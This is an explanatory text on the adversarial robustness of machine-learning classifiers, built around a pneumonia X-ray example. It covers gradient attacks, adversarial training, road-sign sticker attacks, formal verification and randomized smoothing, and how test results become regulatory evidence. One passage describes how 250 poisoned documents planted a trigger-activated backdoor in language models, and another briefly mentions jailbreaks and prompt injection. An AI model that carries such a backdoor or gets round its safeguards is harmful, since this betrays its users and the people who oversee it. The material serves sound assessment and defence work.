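A 224 × 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values, three per pixel. If the values run from 0 to 1, a limit of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets each one change by up to eight of the usual 256 brightness levels, which is hard to see. With an average absolute weight of 0.001, changing one typical value by that much moves the score by about 0.00003. Changing all of them in the directions that raise the score adds $0.0314 \times 150.5 \approx 4.7$. If the score is the log-odds, a rise from −2.35 to +2.35 takes the reported probability of pneumonia from about 9% to 91%.

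Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, noise that adds or subtracts 8/255 at random typically moves the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than the attack does. A classifier can therefore pass the X-ray company's noise test easily and still fail against an attacker.

Neural networks behave almost linearly over very small changes to their input, so an attacker can use the gradient, which measures how strongly each pixel value affects the model's error, in place of a linear model's weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) traces the standard attacks to two earlier papers. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step in the direction of the gradient. Madry and colleagues took many small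 steps and, after each one, brought the image back within the limit on the size of the change. An attacker who has no copy of the model can compute the change on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one, or send the real model many queries and learn from its outputs.

### Adversarial training and its price

Engineers can defend a model by attacking it while they train it. In adversarial training, they replace each training image with the most damaging version that an attack can find, and adjust the parameters to classify that version correctly:

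$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $y$ is the correct answer and $\delta$ is the alteration, which can change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. The formula resembles the one for worst-group training, with the worst alteration in place of the worst-served group.

Researchers commonly run ten attack steps on every image in the inner search, so each training step takes about nine times as much computing as usual. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than $10^{21}$ operations and 300 million synthetic images to train a model for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its robust accuracy was 74%, a record at the time. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of computing, and that reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about $10^{30}$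 operations. In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because some alterations had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit.

Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Where scores existed for ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, the average loss ranged from 4.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10, for models trained to resist the weakest attack, to 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. The average loss on ImageNet was 8.5 points, which may be too low because the comparison used ordinary models trained with their original recipes, even where better recipes existed.

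Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is inherent, and a simplified example shows how it can be. Suppose one visible feature of an X-ray gives the right diagnosis 95% of the time and is too large for an attacker to hide. The image also contains 10,000 faint measurements, each averaging +0.03 in sick patients and −0.03 in healthy ones, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.06 toward the other diagnosis makes that sign wrong 99.9% of the time. Using the faint measurements makes a model more accurate on unaltered images but less accurate under attack, so no training method can produce a model that does best on both.

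Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could remove the conflict. The usual definition requires a model to give the same answer for every alteration within the limit, even one that changes what the image shows. The human test by Bartoldson and colleagues supports this objection, since the labels no longer fitted about a tenth of the attacked images.

The two positions are compatible. The example proves that some data force a choice between accuracy and robustness, but not that chest X-rays do. Better methods have also reduced the loss of accuracy. In Bunzel's figures, robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% ordinary accuracy and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, while the best ordinary model improved only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

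The X-ray company can calculate when the remaining loss is worth accepting. Suppose its ordinary model has a specificity of 0.70 on unaltered images of healthy patients and zero on altered ones, while a robust version has a specificity of 0.67 on unaltered images and 0.40 on altered ones. The robust version raises fewer false alarms only if attackers alter more than about 7% of healthy patients' images.

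### Defences that failed

For years, the usual evidence for a defence was that its inventors had attacked it and failed. Many defences passed this test because they blocked the attack algorithm while leaving the model as fragile as before. Suppose the software rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before passing the image to the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, and often finds a change that works. An attack like this, designed with knowledge of the defence, is called an adaptive attack.

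Such attacks defeated more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning venues, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). The paper cites Uesato et al. (2018), Athalye et al. (2018) and Tramèr et al. (2020).

Researchers responded by agreeing on common tests. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack and excludes defences that merely make gradients useless. Bunzel gives the leaderboard's results as of July 2026.

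| Images | Limit on the change | Models | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 98 | 53.4% | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total (Euclidean distance) | 20 | 76.4% | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 38 | 32.1% | 44.8% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 30 | 46.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% |

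The best ImageNet model on the leaderboard gets 38% of images wrong under a limit half as large as the one in the worked example. The newest model listed dates from 2024, so current methods may do better.

A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares robust ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images under AutoAttack and under a single attack of 100 gradient steps. For 11 of these models, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under the single attack than under AutoAttack, and two of the 11 ranked in the opposite order. A vendor who ran only the single attack could report 48.4% accuracy for a model that scores 42.4% under AutoAttack.

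When AutoAttack finds no damaging change to an image, either none exists or the attack was too weak, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, assembled other combinations of attacks from a larger pool. When the change to each pixel value was limited, these combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences. When the researchers varied the size of the permitted change, all ten ImageNet models in their comparison moved at least two places in the ranking. A result at one limit therefore can't establish which of two products is more robust. Only a proof can rule out a stronger attack, and certified defences provide such proofs for small changes.

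An assessor should give little weight to a defence that only its maker has tested, against attacks chosen in advance. An outside team provides much better evidence if it knows how the defence works and has time to design an attack for it. The team should report what access it had, how many queries it used, and the robust accuracy at several limits on how much the attack can change an image. A simple way to check the attack is to remove the limit. Accuracy should then fall to zero, because the attacker could replace the whole image, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty.

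*Position* (2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define and evaluate. These attacks include jailbreaks, which are requests that get around a model's restrictions, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model reads.

### Stickers on road signs

A product can be hard to fool even if it contains a model that fails in the laboratory. Cars that recognise road signs are a useful case because anyone can put a sticker on a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that altered signs could consistently fool one commercial car on the road, but left open whether other cars were equally vulnerable.

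Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the software. Since they couldn't see inside the cars' systems, they computed each sticker pattern on two publicly available substitute models. They drove towards stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model. They tried each one three times.

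The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfers between academic models in the original papers. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

Both successes involved the stop sign in the same car, so the low average is no comfort to somebody who drives that car. The 28 failures also don't prove that each combination is safe, because three attempts are very few. Even an attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three attempts about one time in twenty.

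Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had detected it. They still remembered it a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If a sticker has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it has only a 35% chance of hiding the sign throughout. But memory makes it easier to plant a false sign, because one detection is enough. A poster with a 10% chance of being detected as a sign at each of ten such moments would succeed 65% of the time.

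Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled had it. Some other difference between the products must matter, and nobody could have predicted the result from the published scores. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that attacks by repeated query are also less effective against cloud image-recognition services than papers suggest, although some papers report success rates above 95%. An inspector therefore needs to test the actual product rather than assume that a published attack will or won't work on it.

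### What attackers have done so far

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database for attacks with adversarial examples and found none. They then examined a security company's detector for phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which experts then had to check. The vast majority of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, attackers had used tricks known for decades. Testing this detector on new kinds of phishing page would therefore give better evidence of its security than testing it with computed noise.

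Finding no reports of such attacks doesn't prove that they never happen, because victims may not notice a successful attack or may keep quiet about it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, some respondents reported altered inputs or poisoned training data. However, ordinary security problems, such as controlling who has access to a system, seemed to worry them more.

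Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could access for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They found that all six of the most studied types of attack were possible in practice, but that research papers often assumed the attacker could alter an unrealistic share of the training data or send an unrealistic number of queries. Outsiders could usually either send inputs to a model and see its outputs, or do neither.

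Some well-known "real-world" cases are also less worrying than they sound. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews some in which the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics attacked a live product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

Cost is probably the main reason that attackers prefer simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and relied on its knowledge of phishing. Researchers rarely consider cost. Only three of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 gave any cost in money. Simple methods may have lost some of their cost advantage since then, because AI tools that write code make technical attacks cheaper.

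### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons the training data acts before the product exists. Some poisoning makes the finished model worse in general. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted harmful documents in the training data of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In models of every size, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount for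 a very large model. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and in earlier work it was easier to produce than, for instance, a backdoor that bypasses a model's safeguards. Attackers also have to get their documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a greater obstacle than producing enough of them.

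The study weakens the argument that a few bad files are harmless in a large data set, but it didn't include image classifiers, so 250 is not a safe limit for X-rays. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the X-ray classifier, because the test images wouldn't contain the trigger. The company would do better to record where each training image came from and who could change it. If it builds on a model that somebody else trained, it needs those records from the supplier too.

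### A test of relevance

Four questions help to decide whether an attack belongs in a product's threat model.

1. Who would gain from it?
2. What access would that person have to the inputs, the model and the training data?
3. Would the effect survive the rest of the system, including the people who use it?
4. Is there a cheaper way to achieve the same thing?

Article 15(5) requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks, so a provider could use its answers to justify its choice of attacks to test.

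The fraudster who wants the X-ray classifier to flag healthy patients can't see the model's parameters, so they would have to compute the change to each image on a substitute model. A radiologist also reads every image and would probably overrule a flag on a lung that looks healthy. Swapping in a sick patient's X-ray would be easier and would fool the radiologist too. The company should therefore first protect the files against tampering, which stops both methods. The company's answers would change if an insurer started using the classifier to approve claims without a radiologist. A dishonest clinic could then alter every image it submits, which is far more than the 7% at which the robust version becomes worthwhile. In that case, the insurer should demand an adaptive attack test.

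Someone with a false identity has a strong motive to fool a border gate that compares travellers' faces with their passport photographs. They control their own face and perhaps the passport photograph, but not the digital image from the camera, so altering each pixel by up to 8/255 is the wrong test. A pattern on a pair of glasses is more realistic, though it would have to work at different angles and in different light without attracting an officer's attention. Borrowing a passport from somebody who looks similar may be easier. Tests should begin with lookalikes, masks and passport photographs that blend two faces, then move on to patterns designed to fool the software. They should also count repeated attempts. If a trick works 5% of the time and the gate allows three independent tries, an attacker will get through about 14% of the time, so limiting the number of tries is a useful defence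 that doesn't require changing the model.

Attackers have the strongest reason to test their methods against a filter that blocks fraudulent card payments. Suppose a thief makes €200 from each approved payment, and a better method raises the approval rate from 20% to 30%. That is worth an extra €20 per stolen card, or €20,000 for a thief with 1,000 cards, which would pay for a lot of experimenting. Each attempted payment also serves as a query, since the thief can see whether it was approved.

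The rest of the system makes the thief's work harder. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how spammers on Facebook have to get past several layers of filters, the first of which are meant to stop attacks that rely on many queries. A payment company could add similar defenses, and a thief can't easily change some inputs, such as the age of the cardholder's account. Simple tricks, such as keeping payments small or imitating the customer's habits, may still work. The company should pay people who understand fraud to try to get payments through the whole system, with a realistic number of cards, and repeat the exercise as tactics change.

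### Attacks as a diagnostic tool

An attack that nobody will carry out can still be worth studying. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives two reasons besides security for studying attacks. They test how a model behaves in the worst case, and they measure how far its decisions differ from those of people. If adding an invisible pattern to an X-ray can reverse a model's diagnosis, the model is using features that no radiologist would rely on, and a new X-ray machine might change those features by accident.

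This is a good reason for engineers to attack their own models during development, but a weaker reason to make robust accuracy an acceptance criterion for a product that nobody is likely to attack this way. In the linear example, the attack moved the score by 4.7 and random noise moved it by 0.012, so a model can be very fragile under attack and quite stable in ordinary use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* concludes that a model that withstands attacks doesn't necessarily sort images as people do. If the company used adversarial training to pass the test, the model might also miss more pneumonia in ordinary patients. The company would do better to use attacks to find suspicious features, then check on X-rays from the five new makes of machine whether those features cause errors.

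## What can be proved or statistically guaranteed about robustness?

With enough random test cases, a company can show, at a chosen level of confidence, that its system fails less often than some limit. With a mathematical proof, it can show that the system never fails on a stated set of inputs. Sampling works on a product of any size, but it can miss rare failures and those that an attacker would look for. Proofs for image classifiers usually cover only changes to an image that are much smaller than those a new X-ray machine causes.

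### Tests without a failure

Suppose the X-ray company tests its software on $n$ independent images and finds no errors. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because software with a failure rate $q$ gets through all $n$ tests with probability $(1-q)^n$. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

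If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. If one test fails, the company needs 473 tests in total to reach 1%.

The calculation assumes that the test images come from the conditions in which hospitals will use the product. If all 299 come from the hospitals that supplied the training data, the bound applies only to those hospitals, and a model that relies on a shortcut could easily pass. Attackers don't draw inputs at random, so the bound doesn't limit how often an attack succeeds.

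The tests must also be independent. Suppose 300 images come from 30 patients, ten each, and the software tends to get either all of a patient's images right or all wrong. The company has then run closer to 30 tests than 300, and the bound is about 9.5% instead of 1%.

### Why sample size can decide a pass

Most real tests turn up some failures. If a product flags a share $\hat p$ of $n$ pneumonia cases, the 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its true sensitivity:

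$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of 85% and accepts a product only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is above that. A product that flags 180 of 200 cases has an interval of about 85.1% to 93.4%, so it passes. A product that flags 90 of 100 has an interval of about 82.6% to 94.5%, so it fails, although both flagged 90% of cases. The second product would have had to flag 92 of its 100 cases to pass.

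This rule protects patients from a product that tested well by luck, but it can also reject a good one. Version 2.1 of the X-ray classifier has to show a sensitivity of at least 0.92 on each new make of machine, which means flagging at least 192 of 200 pneumonia X-rays. If its true sensitivity is 0.95, it has only about a one in three chance of passing. The 200 X-rays are enough to measure sensitivity to within 0.03, but the company would need around 730 for a 90% chance of passing. Even then, the chance of passing on all five makes would be only 59%.

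The company is more likely to pass by luck if it can choose which results to report. Suppose the true sensitivity is exactly 85% at each of 20 hospitals, and the company tests 200 cases at each. Each hospital's test has about a 2.6% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one pass is about 41%. A brochure that mentioned only that hospital would be misleading even though its calculation was correct. The company should name the conditions before the test and report the results for all of them, or use a higher confidence level for each. The robustness claim for version 2.1 avoids this problem because the product has to pass on every machine, so testing more machines can't make a pass easier.

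### How to prove something about a network

For a linear classifier, robustness can be proved in one line. In the earlier example, changing every pixel value by up to 8/255 could move the score by at most 4.7, so no such change can bring an image with a score of −5 above zero.

Proving robustness takes more work for neural networks. Someone first writes down a property, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For the X-ray classifier, the property might be that the pneumonia score stays below zero for every image whose values all lie within 1/255 of a given healthy patient's image. A program called a verifier then looks for a violation. It either proves that none exists, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

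Bound propagation, the basic technique, starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1. One neuron computes $\max(0, x)$, another computes $\max(0, -x)$, and the network adds the results. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so bound propagation gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. This range is too loose to prove the property because the method bounds each neuron separately, and the two can't both reach 1 for the same $x$.

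Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem on the sign of $x$. If $x$ is positive or zero, the second neuron's output is 0 and the sum is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first neuron's output is 0 and the sum is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

In a real network, the verifier may have to split on many neurons, and each split can double the number of cases. With 300 neurons, there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Verifiers avoid most of them by dropping a case as soon as its bounds are good enough to prove robustness there. They also use tighter bounds, which express each neuron's limits as straight-line functions of the inputs instead of single numbers. This preserves some of the connection between neurons.

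### The aircraft networks

The classic test case is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

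Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks in 2017. One requires that a network never select "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Because the inputs are physical quantities, such a property covers a class of encounters, including ones no test flight has produced.

Testing the ten properties on the networks requires 186 checks. These originally took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47, each a specific encounter that engineers can examine.

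### What the competitions show about size

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, began in 2020 and has standardised file formats and hardware since 2021. α,β-CROWN won in 2025. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and runs on GPUs. Its results on six benchmarks give a fair idea of what verifiers can do.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
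|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware detection | 102,000 to 1.5 million | About 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
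| Full-size photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier decided every check on the largest network, partly because some of the 18 checks allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers, a newer type of network, were about 2,000 times smaller, yet the verifier could not decide more than a third of their checks. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since the organisers had removed the easiest checks for the transformers and for both sets of small photographs. On the other hand, the team that supplied the transformers had already simplified them to two or three layers, and these networks classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

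*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part and α,β-CROWN won again. The largest network was still the one with 138 million parameters. The National Academies describe verification as orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, and consider it infeasible to scale existing methods enough to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models.

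Verifiers are also programs, and some of their proofs are wrong. One set of checks in 2025 contained 50 properties that were all false, each with a counterexample that ordinary attacks struggle to find. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of them, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. (The α,β-CROWN team designed this set, and its own tool found all 50 counterexamples.)

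Rounding also causes problems. On the CIFAR-100 networks, a tool called NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN found violations of 29, so they disagreed on at least 19. Kaulen and colleagues had found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and narrowly satisfy it on another. Under their strict rule, which accepted only violations that reappeared on the organisers' computer, NNV was not penalised. When they allowed a rounding error of one millionth, they counted 19 of its proofs as wrong. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026 but acknowledge that borderline verdicts still depend on details of how a computer runs the network. An assessor should therefore ask whether a proof covers the arithmetic of the hardware the hospital will use.

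The second-placed tool in 2026, vibecheck, took two months to build with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Verifiers may therefore come to need much less work to build, but an assessor still needs a reason to trust them. The competition aims in the long term to make verifiers output their proofs in full, so that a separate and simpler program can check each step.

### Randomized smoothing

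Another method, randomized smoothing, works on networks of any size because it doesn't look inside them. The software makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the standard guarantee in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network gives the most common answer with probability at least $p$, then no alteration shorter than

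$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same inverse normal curve as before, and length means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all networks that give the original answer with probability $p$, the most fragile has a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to the attacker's alteration. If the attacker moves the image a distance $d$ towards that boundary, the probability of the original answer falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$. It reaches one half, where the majority could switch, when $d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

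Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the software estimates it from the noisy copies. If all of 299 copies get the same answer, the earlier formula gives 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $R$ is then $0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16$. Even if 10,000 copies all agree, $R$ rises only to about 1.72.

A distance of 1.16 is small for an ordinary image. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of the earlier example, moves each value by $1.16/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.003$, or about three quarters of one brightness level. The attack that changed every value by eight levels has a length of about 12.2, roughly ten times the limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover turning one black pixel white, a change of length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$.

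The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is half the full range from black to white. Engineers normally train the network on noisy images so that it can recognise pneumonia despite such heavy noise, but the noise may hide faint signs of disease. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed answer, so the hospital would have to run the network hundreds of times on every X-ray.

### What the guarantees leave out

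These proofs show that an answer can't change, not that it is right, so the program that always answers "no pneumonia" would get a perfect certificate. The proofs for image classifiers also cover only one image at a time. If the company obtains certificates for 900 of 1,000 test images, the share for future patients still has to be estimated from that sample, with a 95% interval of 88.0% to 91.7%. The company could run the method on each new image as it arrives, but that would only show which answers are stable.

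The guarantee does not cover changes beyond the stated limit, even if they look harmless. Suppose a new X-ray machine produces images that are 10% brighter, a difference a radiologist would barely notice. A pixel value of 0.5 becomes 0.55, and if every value changes by that much, the total change has a length of about 19, or 17 times the limit of 1.16.

The property may also be wrong. An engineer might enter an angle in degrees where the network expects radians, and the verifier would then prove a statement about encounters that never happen. The list of properties may be incomplete too, since proving ten correct properties of a collision-avoidance network doesn't prove that aircraft will avoid each other.

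The proofs also usually omit the rest of the system. If the hospital's software resizes an image before the model receives it, that step alone can change pixels by more than the proof allows. Aircraft safety depends on the whole sequence in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns and the network receives new measurements. Sasaki et al. describe a separate competition category for checking how the controlled system behaves over time, whereas VNN-COMP mostly covers networks alone.

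VNN-COMP includes one set of checks that account for the physics of the system being controlled. They test whether the system stays safe when it starts from any safe state in a defined range. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved that it did in six of the twelve checks and found violations in the other six. But these systems had only two to six state variables, such as position and speed, and the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

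### The ISO/IEC 24029 standards

The standards bodies ISO and IEC cover these methods in a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2021), is an overview of existing methods. In 2025 it was the only international standard on robustness that Europe had adopted, and Tamponi and colleagues call it highly generic. In Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) explain how to select and apply formal methods, including the kinds of verification described above.

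As of June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed Part 3, on statistical methods, as under development, although voting on the draft had closed. The draft is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the British version, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), appeared in February.

The draft would require companies to define the domain of use, set and justify thresholds before testing, test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones, and repeat the tests while the system is in use, more often where the risk is higher. A product counts as robust to a specific disturbance if "the measured failure rate is lower than that threshold". The draft sets no minimum sample size or confidence level. With a limit of 15% failures, a product that flags 90 of 100 pneumonia cases would pass, even though its true sensitivity could plausibly be 83%. A product that flags 9 of 10 would also pass, though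 the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%. An assessor who relies on this standard should add a rule on sample size.

The draft also describes ways to estimate very rare failures without millions of tests. In one of them, multilevel splitting, the company could test the X-ray classifier with 1,000 random disturbances, keep the tenth that bring the score closest to an error, create 1,000 new disturbances similar to those, and repeat. If it takes six such reductions to reach actual errors, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, after several thousand tests. This is only an estimate, because the search may miss a separate group of failures if the disturbances leading to them were far from an error at the start.

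### Should high-stakes uses require proofs?

Ladner and colleagues consider formal guarantees essential for certifying safety-critical systems, and the limits of testing support their view. Failed attacks don't rule out a better attack, and random tests for very rare failures can cost more than a company will spend. A proof avoids both problems for the inputs it covers.

The opposing view is that researchers prove what their tools can handle, which is often not what makes systems fail. The National Academies point out that changes such as different weather matter more than attacks in most applications, and often can't be described as simple changes to pixels. One set of checks in VNN-COMP shows how hard it is to prove robustness to realistic changes. It tests camera movement, a realistic problem for an indoor robot, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is probably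 less than the robot's own vibration would cause.

Some researchers train a second network to imitate a realistic change, then prove that the classifier is right for everything the second network can produce. In a 2025 test on handwritten digits slanted by the second network, three verifiers settled all 72 checks and proved the classifier right in 65. Robustness to realistic changes is a more useful property, but the guarantee depends on how well the second network imitates reality, because the proof doesn't cover any kind of slant that network never produces.

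The objection is much weaker for networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning. Besides ACAS Xu, the competition includes networks from the aviation company Collins Aerospace that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last. Engineers can state what such a network must do, for example that its prediction should move in the right direction when certain sensor readings rise. In 2025, six tools settled all 62 checks on these networks, proving 39 and finding violations in 23.

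The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can write the safety requirement as a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Engineers often can for a small network that steers an aircraft or controls a machine, and a regulator could reasonably demand a proof. Nobody can define in pixels the set of all images from an unfamiliar X-ray machine that show pneumonia. A company that had to supply a proof would supply one about tiny changes to pixels. A test on several hundred pneumonia patients at each of several new hospitals would be far better evidence of how the system will perform on the next patient.

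A general requirement could even do harm, because it would favour networks that are simple enough to verify. The simplified transformers classified about 60% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 93.6% for the best adversarially trained model on the same kind of photographs. If a hospital replaced its pneumonia classifier with a simpler one that came with a proof but missed more cases, it would harm patients in order to protect them from attacks that may never happen.

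## How do robustness tests become evidence in a regulatory assessment?

A robustness test becomes evidence when an outsider can connect its result to a claim made beforehand, to the exact product on sale, and to a legal requirement. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems make these connections through a risk analysis, a technical file and a conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing, before a product is sold, that it meets the legal requirements. Suppose the X-ray company tests version 2.1 of its classifier at a hospital that supplied no training data, and the classifier flags 690 of 730 pneumonia X-rays. Whether that result is good enough depends on what the company claimed in writing before the test.

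### From a risk to a written claim

The work starts with the risk analysis under Article 9. The company has to identify, evaluate and address the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One risk is that the classifier misses pneumonia on images from portable machines, so that very ill patients wait longer for a radiologist.

The company's original claim named five makes of machine but didn't mention portable ones, so after the risk analysis the company has reason to add a line about them. The new line might state that version 2.1, at its factory alarm threshold, flags at least 92% of X-rays from adults with pneumonia at hospitals not in the training data, on fixed and on portable machines. The acceptance criterion might be that the whole 95% interval lies above 92% for each type of machine. The company dates the new line and the criterion before anyone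 opens the test data.

| Machine | Pneumonia X-rays | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 600 | 579 | 96.5% | 94.7% to 97.7% |
| Portable | 130 | 111 | 85.4% | 78.3% to 90.4% |
| All | 730 | 690 | 94.5% | 92.6% to 96.0% |

The total would have passed, but the claim fails on portable machines, where even the upper end of the interval is below 92%.

The company could now retrain the model, exclude portable machines from the operating domain, or have the software send every portable image straight to a radiologist. Excluding portable machines is cheapest, but wards would probably connect them anyway, and Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse. Sending the images to a radiologist seems better, provided the company's tests show that the software reliably recognises portable images. The company shouldn't lower the criterion to 75% and count the same 130 images as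 a pass. It should test any weaker claim on new images.

### The technical file

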